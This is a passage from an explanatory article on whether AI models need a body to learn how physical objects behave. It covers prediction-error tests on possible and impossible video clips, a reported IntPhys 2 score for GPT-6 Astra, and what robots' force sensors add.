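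Another explanation is that the models learned more than the test could detect. All these scores depend on prediction error, and Su and colleagues found that the surprise scores for possible and impossible clips were so similar that noise could easily determine the result. The classifiers that Punzo and colleagues trained extracted much more information from a similar model.

Multimodal models, which learn from text, images and video but have no bodies, may eventually settle whether a model needs a body to learn how objects behave. If GPT-6 Astra's 77.4% on IntPhys 2 is confirmed and applies to the held-out clips, such models have already closed more than half the gap between the best model score of June 2025 and the human score. It would then be hard to argue that a model needs a body to notice that a ball has passed through a brick. A body might still matter for judging whether a peg is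 fully in its hole or a grip is firm, because people draw on years of handling things and a camera shows very little. Robots' force sensors record the kind of information a camera misses, so this part of people's lead could also shrink if developers trained models on enough of it.
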